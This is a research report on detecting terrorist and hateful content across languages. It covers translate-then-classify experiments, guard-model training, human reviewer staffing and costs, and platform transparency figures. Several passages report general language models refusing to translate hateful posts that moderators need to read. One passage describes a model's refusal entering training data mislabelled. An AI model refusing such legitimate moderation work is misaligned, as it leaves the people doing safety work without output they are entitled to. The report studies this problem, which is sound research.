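Analysts can now read far more than they could when ISD began its East African study, in which it sorted 600 of 5,509 posts by theme. Translating all of them would cost about $33 at Google's list price if the posts averaged 300 characters. A team could read everything in English, or have a general language model sort it, and check a sample with a native speaker. Researchers have already used machine translation to compare Islamic State Khorasan's Arabic and English magazines.

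Before analysts can read posts, they have to find the accounts, and a translated search term often differs from the one supporters use. They also have to judge what a word means in context. Ayad and colleagues separated posts that promoted violent jihad from those about the "greater jihad", a believer's struggle with their own failings, and a translation that renders both as "jihad" does not show which is meant. Elswah and colleagues, who did not speak all four languages they studied, worked with organisations in Tunisia, Kenya, India and Peru to avoid such mistakes. Ayad does not say how ISD's analysts read posts in six languages on Facebook.

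People who work to prevent radicalisation could also benefit from translation. Ayad recommends that governments study the grievances in supporters' posts and answer them with concrete action as well as messages. Translation would let a youth worker or local official follow arguments in a language nobody in the office speaks. They would still depend on specialists to find the posts, and a mistranslated grievance could lead them to respond to a complaint nobody had made.

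Access to data has become a greater obstacle than language in some respects. ISD measured views in East Africa with CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts that Meta has since shut down. Shahid and colleagues suggest the European Union's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to data from the largest platforms, as a possible substitute.

### What a fair comparison of languages would require

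All three audits include only accounts that were still online, so none shows what share of terrorist content the platforms catch. Only Facebook knows how many similar accounts it removed in January 2026. If it removed 1,500, the 158 accounts in McCafferty's audit would represent a failure rate of about 10%, but if it removed 15, the rate would be more than 90%.

Comparisons between languages are even weaker. Bengali supporters may post more, have a larger audience or attract more attention from analysts, and any of these could produce striking examples even if moderation were the same across languages. The Kurdish accounts stayed online, but nobody counted how many other Kurdish accounts were removed.

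ISD's analysts already use the platforms' own tools to report the accounts they find. For a better test, they could report 50 equally blatant accounts in each of several languages during the same week and check how many were still online a month later. If Facebook removed 40 of the English accounts and 25 of the Bengali ones, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The analysts would have to match the accounts by size and type of content, because platforms may act faster on large accounts or familiar videos. This would measure only how platforms respond to reports, not how well they find posts by themselves, but it would separate the effect of language from several of the other explanations.

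## Experiments on detecting harmful text with and without translation

Laboratory tests can separate weak language tools from weak enforcement, which audits of live platforms cannot easily do. Researchers run the same labelled posts through detection software in the original language and in English translation, and no reviewers or company policies affect the result. Nearly all of these tests use hate speech and abuse, not terrorist content.

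### Meta's comparison of the two routes

In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a team at Meta compared classifying posts in their original language with translating them first. The team gathered ten public datasets covering 17 languages, from 500 Hebrew posts to 21,000 in Brazilian Portuguese, and used only posts that people had written and labelled. It tested eight open-source classifiers, some built for one language and others for many, and four translation systems: OpenAI's GPT-4o, two small language models from Meta and Google, and NLLB, Meta's older 200-language translator.

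A classifier works best on the kind of text it was trained on, so one trained on French social media posts will do worse on French video comments. The team therefore separated matched classifiers, trained on part of the same dataset they were tested on, from unmatched ones, trained on other data. Platforms usually have only an unmatched classifier for a low-resource language, because labelled posts are scarce.

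The team scored each combination by AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for flagging a post falls. In symbols, AUC = ∫ TPR d(FPR), where TPR is recall and FPR is the false-alarm rate. As with the OmniTOX score, this area is the chance that an abusive post scores higher than a harmless one. For example, if two abusive posts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the abusive post scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and anything lower means the classifier tends to score harmless posts higher than abusive ones.

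The table lists the best AUC for each route and orders the languages from least to most text in FineWeb2, which the team used to gauge a language's resources.

| Language | Web documents (millions) | Matched classifier | Unmatched classifier | Translated into English first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.3 | 0.88 | – | 0.99 |
| Kannada | 2.3 | – | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Telugu | 2.8 | – | 0.43 | 0.49 |
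| Malayalam | 3.4 | – | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Tamil | 5.5 | – | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Hebrew | 13.6 | – | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 20.6 | – | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Thai | 35.9 | – | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Ukrainian | 47.6 | – | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Arabic (Levantine posts) | 57.8 | – | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Turkish | 88.8 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Portuguese | 189.9 | – | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Italian | 219.1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| French | 332.6 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
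| Spanish | 405.6 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| German | 427.7 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Russian | 605.5 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Translating text before classifying it beat the best unmatched classifier in 13 of 16 languages. It beat the best matched classifier in three of seven languages, but only narrowly in German and Turkish. The comparison somewhat favors translation because the team picked the best combination after seeing the scores and had more combinations to choose from with translation. When the team used the same classifier with and without translation, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

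A classifier with a good AUC can still miss most abusive posts at the false-alarm rates a platform can accept. Suppose that the scores of abusive and harmless posts follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the platform accepts one false alarm per thousand harmless posts. A classifier with an AUC of 0.90 would then catch about 10% of the abusive posts, and one with an AUC of 0.99 about 58%. In Ukrainian, where translation raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.85, the share caught would rise from about 0.5% to only about 5%.

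### Why the low-resource results are hard to read

Translation helped more in languages with more web text and in those that were translated better into English. The gain rose with the amount of web text for all four translation systems, most steeply for NLLB. The team warned that translation could therefore widen the gap between well-served and badly served languages. Platforms would get the least help in the languages where they have the fewest tools.

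The data behind this conclusion are weak for languages with little web text. Of the seven languages with the least, only Amharic had scores above 0.5. In the other six, both routes did worse than guessing, yet four of translation's 13 wins came from these languages, such as 0.45 against 0.42 in Kannada. Five of the six share a single collection of abusive comments, so the low scores may be due to that collection, perhaps to how its annotators defined abuse. Without the six, translation won in nine of ten languages, all of which have at least 35 million web documents.

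Amharic was the least-resourced language but had the best score after translation. This is encouraging for other low-resource languages, but it is a single result on 1,501 posts. It is also odd, because the best translator for Amharic was Meta's small Llama model, while GPT-4o did best in nine of the better-resourced languages. The Llama model sometimes refused to translate offensive posts. If it refused mostly hateful ones in Amharic, and the English classifier scored the refusals higher than ordinary sentences, the scores would separate hateful posts from the rest well even without good translation. Rerunning the test without the refused posts would show whether refusals explain the result.

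The translation systems in the study date from 2022 to early 2025. Tencent's tests in November 2026 found that the strongest general models translated lower-resource languages nearly as well as others. If translating text before classifying it helps more when the translation is better, the gain should now be larger in those languages. Classification in the original language has also improved, so the comparison needs to be repeated with current models.

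### What translation loses

When a classifier reads translated text, it can score only what the translator kept. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) lists twelve kinds of non-standard writing in social media posts, including slang, stretched words, odd capitals and disguised swearing. A translator can correct these features, copy them, find equivalents, leave them out or tone them down. Many language models correct them by default. Toning them down affects moderation more directly, for example when a translator turns a vulgar insult into a mild complaint.

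An invented example shows how several small losses in translation combine. Members of two rival gardening clubs share a forum and write in a regional dialect. One club calls the other "salties", after a folk tale about a man who ruined his neighbour's field with salt. A member writes: "Saaalties at the gate again. Remember grandmother and the moles." In another local tale, the grandmother flooded the moles' tunnels, so everyone on the forum reads the post as a threat to flood the rival plots. A fluent translation might be: "The snacks are at the gate again. Do you remember Grandma and the moles?"

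The translator corrected the mocking spelling and replaced the insult with the word's standard meaning. It translated the allusion word for word, but an English reader doesn't know the tale. No classifier working from the English could reasonably flag the post. Similarly, in terrorist material, a religious quotation that sympathisers recognise as a call to fight can read in translation as ordinary piety, and coded terms like those in Kenya's elections are translated as their harmless literal meanings.

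Alastruey and colleagues call it deleted toxicity when a translation contains less abusive language than the original, and added toxicity when it contains more, for example by turning an affectionate joke into an insult. They concentrate on added toxicity because people who use translation tools complain about it more. Moderators have to worry about both, since deletion hides harmful posts and addition creates false alarms.

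These losses are worst in dialect and mixed-language posts, so *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) advises developers to treat translation as a design choice that affects the result. A project on Singlish, the mixed English of Singapore, involved people in the translation to preserve harmful expressions, but *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) reports that context-dependent abuse remained hard to detect.

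Some of the loss is avoidable. Nishimwe and colleagues found that a language model's translations matched human ones better when the instructions spelled out how to treat slang and spelling. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes how leading models turned terse or slangy requests into polished prose when translating training examples for a safety classifier. The company therefore made each model name a text's tone before translating it, and banned any "improvement". A moderation team could give the same instructions and add a glossary of a group's coded terms.

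### When a model refuses to translate

Some general language models decline to translate hateful posts because their developers train them to avoid harmful output. This is rare on ordinary text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that the translator's safety filter blocked ten of 17,495 sentences being translated into standard English, mostly for violent insults or sexual content that mentioned minors. But moderators most need to read posts of this kind.

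After finding refusals in its own tests, the Meta team trained the small Llama model further on translation examples. The retrained model translated every previously refused post in a sample that annotators checked. It also improved detection in 11 of 17 languages, most of them well resourced, but could make detection worse in low-resource ones.

A refusal does more damage when nobody notices it. Astroware AI found that one model had answered a request with a refusal in Swahili, which an English keyword filter missed, so the refusal entered the data with a "harmless" label. A moderation system with the same flaw would score the polite refusal instead of the post and could leave the post up. If platforms can recognise a refusal, they could treat it as a warning sign and send the post to a reviewer. In the Meta team's samples, every output that software flagged as a refusal in Thai and German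 was one, compared with only 40% in Levantine Arabic.

Refusals to translate also obstruct propagandists, but unevenly. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models 1,357 harmful texts to translate. On average, the models produced harmful translations of about half the texts, but the rate varied widely between models. Safeguards are also often weaker in low-resource languages.

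Dedicated translation models avoid refusals because developers train them only to translate. Both sides can benefit from this, but a propagandist needs only one system that will translate a text, whereas a platform needs its chosen system to translate every post. Refusals therefore probably hinder moderators more than propagandists, unless the platform uses a dedicated model or one without refusal training.

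### Translating the training data instead

Developers can also use translation to create training data. They can translate labelled examples into many languages, train one classifier on all of them, and run it on posts in their original languages. This way, they pay for translation once instead of for every post.

Several recent safety classifiers use this method or others to cover many languages. Most of these "guard models" screen what people type into chatbots, and some also check the replies. PolyGuard (2025) was trained partly on examples translated by language models. Qwen3Guard (2025) covers many languages and sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Astroware AI's classifier covers 46 languages, including Arabic, Urdu, Swahili, Somali, Amharic and Hausa, but not Pashto, Tajik or Kurdish. Its Arabic examples are in Modern Standard Arabic, so they do little to help it classify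 text in dialect.

An early version of the company's classifier, trained on English, missed far more harmful prompts in translation than in English. A later version, whose non-English training examples were all harmful, treated unfamiliar scripts as a sign of danger and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. The company then trained the classifier on translated pairs of harmful and harmless examples. The examples in each pair shared a topic and vocabulary, but the harmless one had a different purpose, such as journalism, history or law. Classifiers for terrorist content need the same training to tell claims of responsibility from news reports.

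On seven sets of chatbot prompts, the smaller version of the classifier missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. At that rate, a million harmless posts would produce 43,000 false alarms. Ordinary posts should produce fewer, because the test prompts include many borderline cases, but social media posts differ from chatbot requests in ways the tests did not cover.

Developers can sometimes do without translation by training on data from a related language. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, studied 14 languages and found that linguistic similarity was the best predictor of whether hate-speech data from one language would help in another. This approach should therefore work better for Urdu, which is closely related to Hindi, than for Somali, whose closest large relative, Oromo, also has little labelled data.

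### Language models as judges

A general language model can also act as the classifier if a developer gives it a rule and asks whether a post breaks that rule. The Meta team tried this with the small Llama model. Translating the post first improved the model's accuracy in six of seven low-resource languages. An ordinary English classifier working from the same translations also beat the Llama model in six of the seven. The tests in these languages probably used several of the datasets on which ordinary classifiers did worse than guessing. Results from a small 2024 model are also weak evidence about the best current ones.

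Stronger models are more consistent when text is translated, but they still change some labels. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) asked five models to label posts as hateful, offensive or normal, first in Urdu and then in English translation. The label changed for 15.9% to 31.6% of posts, depending on the model. The three leading commercial models changed at most 18% of labels, while two small open models changed at least 27%.

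Between 2.4% and 9.9% of posts were labelled harmful in English but normal in Urdu. The researchers treat these as harmful posts missed in Urdu, but some may be false alarms in English, because a changed label does not show which label was right. The remaining changes either moved a post between hateful and offensive or hid abuse by making a harmful post look normal in English.

The choice of translator mattered about as much as the choice of model. On a sample of 125 posts, the three commercial models changed 12% to 15% of their labels when Google Translate put the posts into English, and 19% to 25% when a small version of NLLB did. Depending on the model, labels matched across the two translators for only 77% to 86% of posts. Kara-Isitt and colleagues also cite earlier work in which translating first improved results in three low-resource South Asian languages, and other work in which it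 failed on mixed-language text. Both findings fit the Urdu results, which suggest that translation helps when it is good.

Ready-made tools also do worse than specialised ones in Arabic. *Detecting Hope, Hate, and Emotion in Arabic Textual Speech and Multi-modal Memes* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2025) tested several tools on 606 Arabic memes. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 51 out of 100, Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 64, and a Gemini model with extra training on Arabic memes scored 76. These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over hateful and harmless memes. OpenAI's tool checks for hate only in text, not images, which explains part of its low score. The ranking agrees with the Meta team's finding that matched training data are hard to beat. AlDahoul and Zaki name dialects as a remaining weakness.

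### Few tests on terrorist content

Very few published tests cover terrorist content in Arabic, Pashto, Somali, Urdu or Swahili, and none appears to compare classifying the original text with classifying a translation. The shortage was already evident in 2021, when *A survey on extremism analysis using Natural Language Processing* listed public datasets that were mainly in English, alongside English-language magazines such as *Dabiq* and *Inspire*. *Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech* (2018) describes an earlier collection of about 50,000 tweets by more than 350 jihadists, 40% of them in English and 30% in Arabic.

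*Beyond Dataset Creation* (Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest thing to a public test set in Arabic. The set contains English, French and Arabic texts labelled for how radical they are and whether they call for action. In a related project, *Cloaked Classifiers* (2024), the Arabic part consisted mainly of religious texts about jihadism, and the experiments on calls for action used only the English and French parts. A classifier trained on such Arabic data could learn to pick out Arabic religious writing in general.

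Dong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research*, tested models on English-language posts from the American far right and far left and found that the best GPT model outperformed BERT, an older type of classifier. They also warn that social media datasets can include harmless posts labelled as extremist, such as a headline about an Islamic State hack or a line that encourages prayer. For Somali, *Detection of Somali-written Fake News and Toxic Messages on the Social Media* (2025) introduced labelled posts and a language model, but the labels cover toxicity and fake news, not support for al-Shabaab.

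Translation may work better on some terrorist content than on abuse. Official statements use formal language, which translators handle best, and the names of groups, places and commanders usually survive translation. A classifier could recognise a claim of responsibility from these features even in slightly clumsy English. Supporters' comments are closer to the gardening-club example, with dialect, nicknames and allusions. The two kinds of text need separate tests, because good results on official statements would not show that the same system works on the comments beneath them.

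### Detecting machine-translated text

Platforms might also look for machine translation itself as a sign of coordinated propaganda. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, tested how well software can identify, without the original text, whether a person or a machine produced a translation. They tested English, Spanish, Afrikaans and Swahili. Of these, Swahili is the only language in which East African militants are known to publish heavily.

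General language models were bad at detecting machine translations. In Swahili, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 caught 14% to 27% of machine translations of formal text and 37% to 46% of conversational ones. They also mislabelled 17% to 27% of human translations as machine translations. Across all four languages, models given a few labelled examples caught about 45% of the worst translations but only about 16% of the best.

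Smaller models trained for the task did better on longer passages. The best Swahili result came from conversational passages of up to 300 tokens, typically two to five sentences, where the detector caught 87% of machine translations and wrongly flagged 19% of human ones. On single sentences from the same source, the same type of model caught 58% and wrongly flagged 48%, which is close to guessing. Many social media posts are no longer than a sentence. Detection also got worse in English and Spanish on text from translation systems absent from the training data, and the Swahili tests included no such systems.

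Even at its best, the detector's flag would be a poor reason to remove a post. If 1,000 of 10,000 Swahili posts were machine translations, the detector would correctly flag about 870 of them and wrongly flag about 1,670 of the other 9,000, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. Most of the correctly flagged posts would come from innocent users.

The signal is more useful to analysts who study one outlet over time, because they can correct for a known error rate. For example, a detector that catches 87% of machine translations might flag 19% of an outlet's older newsletters, which volunteers had translated, and 60% of its recent ones. The share of recent newsletters translated by machine would then be about (60 − 19) / (87 − 19), or 60%. Such an estimate could begin to measure how common AI translation has become, which case reports cannot. It would be too low if the outlet used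 a newer translator than those the detector had trained on, so analysts would need to test the detector on that translator's output first.

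## Detection in real traffic and the number of human reviewers

Researchers usually test classifiers on collections in which harmful posts are far more common than on a live platform, which makes the classifiers look more precise than they are. Two studies of tweets from September 2022 measured how much worse detection gets on real traffic and how many people a platform would need to review the flagged posts. The number of reviewers matters because machine translation lets them read more languages but doesn't give them more hours.

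### Why benchmark scores mislead

For *HATEDAY* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues drew 240,000 tweets at random from a complete record of one day on Twitter. They took 20,000 in each of eight languages, and another 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English. Three trained annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average 0.7% were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

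The team scored each model by average precision. To calculate it, researchers sort the posts from highest to lowest score, note the precision at each hateful post, and average those values. If the only two hateful posts rank first and fourth, the values are 1/1 and 2/4, which average 75%. If they rank tenth and fortieth, the values are 1/10 and 2/40, which average 7.5%. A random order scores about the base rate, so average precision, unlike AUC, drops when hateful posts are rare.

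Across all models and languages, average precision was 87.2% on short sentences written to test known weaknesses, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of the drop is due to academic datasets containing a much larger share of hate than random tweets do. A score of 9.4% is about 13 times better than guessing, but a platform that deleted whatever these models flagged would mostly delete tweets that broke no rule.

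Many of the errors were offensive tweets that contain the same swear words as hate speech but do not attack a group. These made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in a typical sample. Models also flagged tweets that quoted hateful remarks to question them, and replies that nobody could judge without seeing the conversation.

With the best model for each language, average precision was 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Among the European languages, French scored 37.7%, but English scored only 10.1%, slightly below Arabic at 10.2%. English has far more labelled data than any other language, and across the samples Tonneau and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of labelled data and performance. Models did better where the groups attacked in real tweets matched those covered by academic datasets. In the Nigerian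 sample, a classifier built for Nigerian Twitter scored 30.9%, against 8.6% for Google's Perspective API, although its developers had used a definition of hate close to the annotators' own. A small set of posts from a particular militant group may therefore help a platform more than a large general collection.

### What Twitter removed

The 2026 audit by Tonneau and colleagues uses tweets from the same day and raises the total to 540,000. For each language or country, it has 30,000 random tweets and 15,000 chosen in proportion to the likes, replies, retweets and quotes they had when researchers collected them, about ten minutes after posting. Annotators found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average. This is less than in the earlier study, probably because they applied Twitter's rule of the time, which did not protect political groups. About one hateful tweet in twelve was violent. Extrapolating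 the rate of hateful tweets to the whole day gives roughly 225,000 in the eight languages.

Five months later, the team checked which tweets were still available. About 20% of the hateful ones were gone, but this overstates how much Twitter removed, because it includes tweets that users deleted themselves. Only 8.6% were gone because Twitter had suspended the account. The table shows removal alongside the base rate and the best classifier's average precision.

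| Language | Hateful tweets | Removed within five months | Average precision of best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 20% | 31% |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 23% | 2% |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 18% | 28% |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 22% | 8% |
| German | 0.25% | 16% | 12% |
| English | 0.19% | 26% | 11% |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 24% | 8% |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 9% | 21% |

Removal bears little relation to how well software detects hate in a language. The audit also does not show that Twitter moderated hate worse in Arabic or Turkish than in English. With only 32 to 181 hateful tweets per language, it could have detected only differences of roughly 18 points or more.

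Hateful tweets were about as likely to disappear as comparable harmless ones. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Twitter could evidently act in languages other than English, because 59% of Arabic adult tweets and 72% of Turkish ones had disappeared, compared with 30% of English ones. Account suspensions accounted for most of the extra removals. Signs of automated posting explained only about a quarter of the gap between these categories and ordinary tweets, which suggests that Twitter was also acting on the content. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, although the sample contained only 60 violent tweets.

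Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, after the tweets were posted but before the researchers checked whether they were still available. The researchers attribute the results mainly to the previous management, because platforms remove most content soon after it appears and the previous moderators stayed for about a month after the purchase. They checked only once, in February 2023, so they could not confirm when the tweets were removed.

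### Ranking posts for reviewers

The researchers then tested whether software could have done better by itself, using Perspective, widely used open-source classifiers and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. No threshold on any classifier gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets but also flagged a great many harmless ones. Current systems may do better, because GPT-5.1 judged each tweet without the conversation or the account's history, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

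Even simple phrase searches produce false alarms. The team searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases that call for killing or exterminating a group, such as "death to Jews" in English, French and Spanish. Of the 90 matches, only five were real calls for violence.

The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. Averaged across languages, half of the hateful tweets fell within the highest-scoring 3.2%. At a base rate of 0.29%, a team that read that 3.2% would find one hateful tweet in about every 22, compared with one in about 345 if it read tweets at random. This makes the scores useful for triage, with people making the final decision.

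### Simulating the reviewers

To work out how much a given staff could achieve, the researchers calculated the number of tweets that reviewers can judge in a day:

N = M × r × h / k

Here M is the number of moderators, r the number of tweets each reads per hour, h the hours in a shift and k the number of people who read each tweet. In their main case r is 100, h is 8 and k is 3. They assumed that 31% of the moderators worked on hate speech, the share of Twitter's manual decisions in 2024 that concerned hate speech.

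Twitter reported 81 moderators for German in autumn 2023, so about 25 would have worked on hate speech. They could have judged some 6,700 tweets a day, around half a percent of the German total. The simulation gave them the tweets with the highest combination of hate score and early engagement. The order matters so much because engagement was extremely uneven. Two-thirds of hateful tweets had no engagement in the first ten minutes, and 11% of hateful tweets received 80% of the engagement.

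With the number of moderators Twitter reported, moderation would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. The reduction was meaningful in English, French and German but almost zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Roughly 1,000 moderators were enough for a high reduction in German, but a similar reduction in Arabic required at least ten times as many. Arabic users wrote about nine times as many tweets as German users, and the classifier was worse at ranking Arabic tweets.

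The simulation is generous in counting engagement from the first ten minutes as prevented, because it uses that engagement to choose tweets, so in practice it would already have happened. The researchers treat it as a stand-in for later exposure. They also assume that reviewers act quickly and judge correctly. But few platforms have three people read every post, so the staffing estimates are probably too high.

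### What enough reviewers would cost

The table gives the simulated cost of reaching two targets under different working practices. Percentages refer to Twitter's 2021 revenue.

| Target | Readers per tweet | Tweets per hour | Moderators, eight languages | English | German | Eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 1.3% | $20.7m | 7.9% |
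| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 1 | 100 | 7,222 | 0.4% | $6.9m | 2.6% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 0.2% | $3.4m | 1.3% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 100 | 26,654 | 8.2% | $13.6m | 16.6% |

In the main case, a platform would need 21,665 moderators for hate speech alone, about 30 times as many as Twitter seems to have had. Their wages would cost roughly $400 million a year, not counting management, training or software.

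Tonneau and colleagues consider this affordable because the fines for failing to moderate can be larger. Britain can fine a platform up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and Germany's law at the time allowed fines of up to €50 million. But the cost for all eight languages together, 7.9% of revenue, is above the EU's maximum fine of 6%. A company will also consider the fines it expects to pay, which may be far below the maximum. The EU's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for transparency failures. Although German tweets were subject to a removal law in 2022, Twitter removed hate in German no more often than in other languages.

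Translation could let a platform share reviewers between languages. The simulation ties each moderator to one language, so German reviewers with spare time can't help with Arabic. If reviewers could read translations, a platform could send the highest-risk posts in any language to whoever was free. The top 3.2% of a day's Arabic tweets is about 390,000 tweets, which would cost around $780 to translate at Google's list price if they averaged 100 characters. Reading each one three times would take about 11,700 hours, which would cost $234,000 a day at $20 an hour for American reviewers, or about $53,000 at the Egyptian wage the researchers assume. For a language as large as Arabic, hiring people who read it would therefore be cheaper than translating for reviewers in rich countries, and they would also catch meaning that translation loses.

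Staffing needs are different for small languages. A platform with a few thousand Tajik posts a day doesn't have enough work for a Tajik team, but it still needs someone on duty at night and during holidays. Machine translation would give it some cover at all hours, with one part-time Tajik speaker checking difficult cases.

### Reviewers that platforms report

DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains that the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language, so they need not give figures for Arabic, Somali, Pashto or Bengali. X, formerly Twitter, published its first count in autumn 2023, and the Daily Dot and DutchNews' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023) reported the figures. X's *DSA Transparency Report*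 gives a later count for April to September, probably of 2024.

| Language | X, autumn 2023 | X, probably 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All moderators | 2,294 | 1,275 |
| German | 81 | 69 |
| French | 52 | 67 |
| Portuguese | 41 | 5 |
| Spanish | 20 | 15 |
| Italian | 2 | 1 |
| Dutch | 1 | None listed |

The later figures count each moderator once, by main language, which was English for 1,117 of the 1,275 (88%). X also listed people with a second language, including 41 for Spanish and 22 for Portuguese, so the fall in Portuguese is smaller than it looks.

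Moderator counts are hard to interpret without the number of posts. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the two, using reports from 2023 and 2024. Relative to post volume, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube and 7.5% as many on X. According to The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*, X had 27 moderators for every million daily posts in English. Arabic had 7% of that ratio, or about two per million. X had one moderator for some 92,000 Bulgarian tweets a day, and about the same number of moderators for 78 times as many Italian tweets. Some 16 million of X's users in the EU had no moderator for their national language.

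TikTok has more reviewers but has cut their number sharply. Kroet (2024) reported that it had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, with none for Maltese or Irish. INACH, a network of groups that work against online hate, uses 2024–25 reports to list TikTok's staff by language, including 1,524 for English, 532 for German and 17 for Estonian. Social Media Today (2026) gives the latest total as 3,738 for the first half of 2026, which is 64 more than six months earlier but 41% below the 2024 figure, while TikTok's EU audience has grown to 189 million a month. In the same half-year TikTok removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review.

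In early 2026, platforms published their first reports in a common EU format, covering the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found that the format only partly made moderator numbers easier to compare across languages. Meta described all its moderators as proficient in English, and some of its Spanish and Portuguese speakers also handle posts from outside Europe. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators without specifying a language. X reported more English speakers than moderators. A moderator who speaks three languages can be counted three times, so adding up the figures for each language overstates the number of staff.

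In the same reports, platforms must state how accurate their automated systems are in each of the 24 official EU languages. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country. The overall figures look far better than those in the Twitter studies. X reported 99.8% precision and 98.7% recall, and TikTok 97.6% and 93.8%. Facebook reported 96% precision but only 52% recall.

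These figures cannot be compared directly with average precision on random tweets because they cover every kind of violation, including spam and nudity, which software recognises more easily than hate. Recall also depends on how a company finds the violations its system missed. If it counts only those that users reported or reviewers saw, recall will look high in languages where few people report or review. Definitions can vary so widely that YouTube's figures for recall are 0.15% for users' posts and 99.96% for advertisements.

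### Meta's plan for AI-first enforcement

Meta has proposed to rely much less on human reviewers. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), Meta says its newer AI systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages, and can follow slang, emoji and regional code words that change quickly. Meta will let a system take over enforcement only after it has consistently outperformed existing methods in tests. People will still write the rules, check the systems and handle the most serious decisions, such as final appeals against disabled accounts.

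Meta reports early results in three areas. One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into giving away their passwords, none of which any review team had caught. Another found more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. User reports of accounts impersonating well-known people fell by 80%. Meta gives no figures for terrorist content in any language.

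Scams and impersonation are favourable tests because a false web address or a copied profile picture can be checked and looks much the same in every language. A recruitment essay in Pashto offers fewer such clues. The 98% figure describes which languages the systems accept, and Meta's translation model accepts about 1,600 languages but translates only about 130 well. Speakers of the remaining languages make up a small share of internet users, but some of them live where militant groups recruit.

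In a broader set of figures released the same day, *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram. The share is small partly because it divides mistakes by everything users posted, hundreds of billions of items a quarter, rather than by the items removed. It therefore does not measure precision, and the summary does not break it down by language.

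Starting with its next reports, Meta also plans to use AI to measure how much violating content remains. This could improve estimates in languages where the company has few reviewers. It could also hide failures, because a system that misses Somali propaganda during enforcement may miss it again during measurement, and the report would then show little propaganda and few removals. Meta could guard against this by having Somali speakers label a random sample.

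If Meta's systems work as well on terrorist content as on solicitation, the shortage of reviewers and the need to translate posts for them would matter far less. The Twitter studies are a reason for caution, since every automated system they tested either missed most of the hate or flagged too many harmless tweets. But unlike Meta's systems, those systems could not use information about the account, its contacts or the images attached to a post.

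### From hate speech in 2022 to terrorist content now

The Twitter studies cover written hate speech in eight large languages, of which only Arabic and English are main languages of jihadist propaganda. The 2026 audit has no category for terrorism, so its findings apply only in part to terrorist content. Twitter's management, staff and rules have also all changed since 2022.

The largest difference is how rare terrorist content is. If ten posts in a million were terrorist content, and classifiers ranked them as well as they ranked hate, half would be in the top 3.2% of posts. Reviewers would have to read 32,000 posts to find those five. With three readers per post at $20 an hour, each terrorist post found would cost about $3,800, compared with about $13 for a hateful tweet. A platform would need much more accurate ranking. If half the terrorist posts were in the top 0.1%, the cost of finding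 each one would fall to $120.

Platforms have better signals for detecting terrorist content than hate speech. They can match known videos by hash and trace suspended users who return under new names. X's *TERREG Report 2025*, required by the EU law on terrorist content, says that of the accounts X suspends for links to violent groups, technology flags the vast majority before anyone reports them. Authorities sent X only 15 removal orders in 2025, so nearly all enforcement depended on X's own detection. The report does not total the removals or break them down by language, so precision and recall are unknown.

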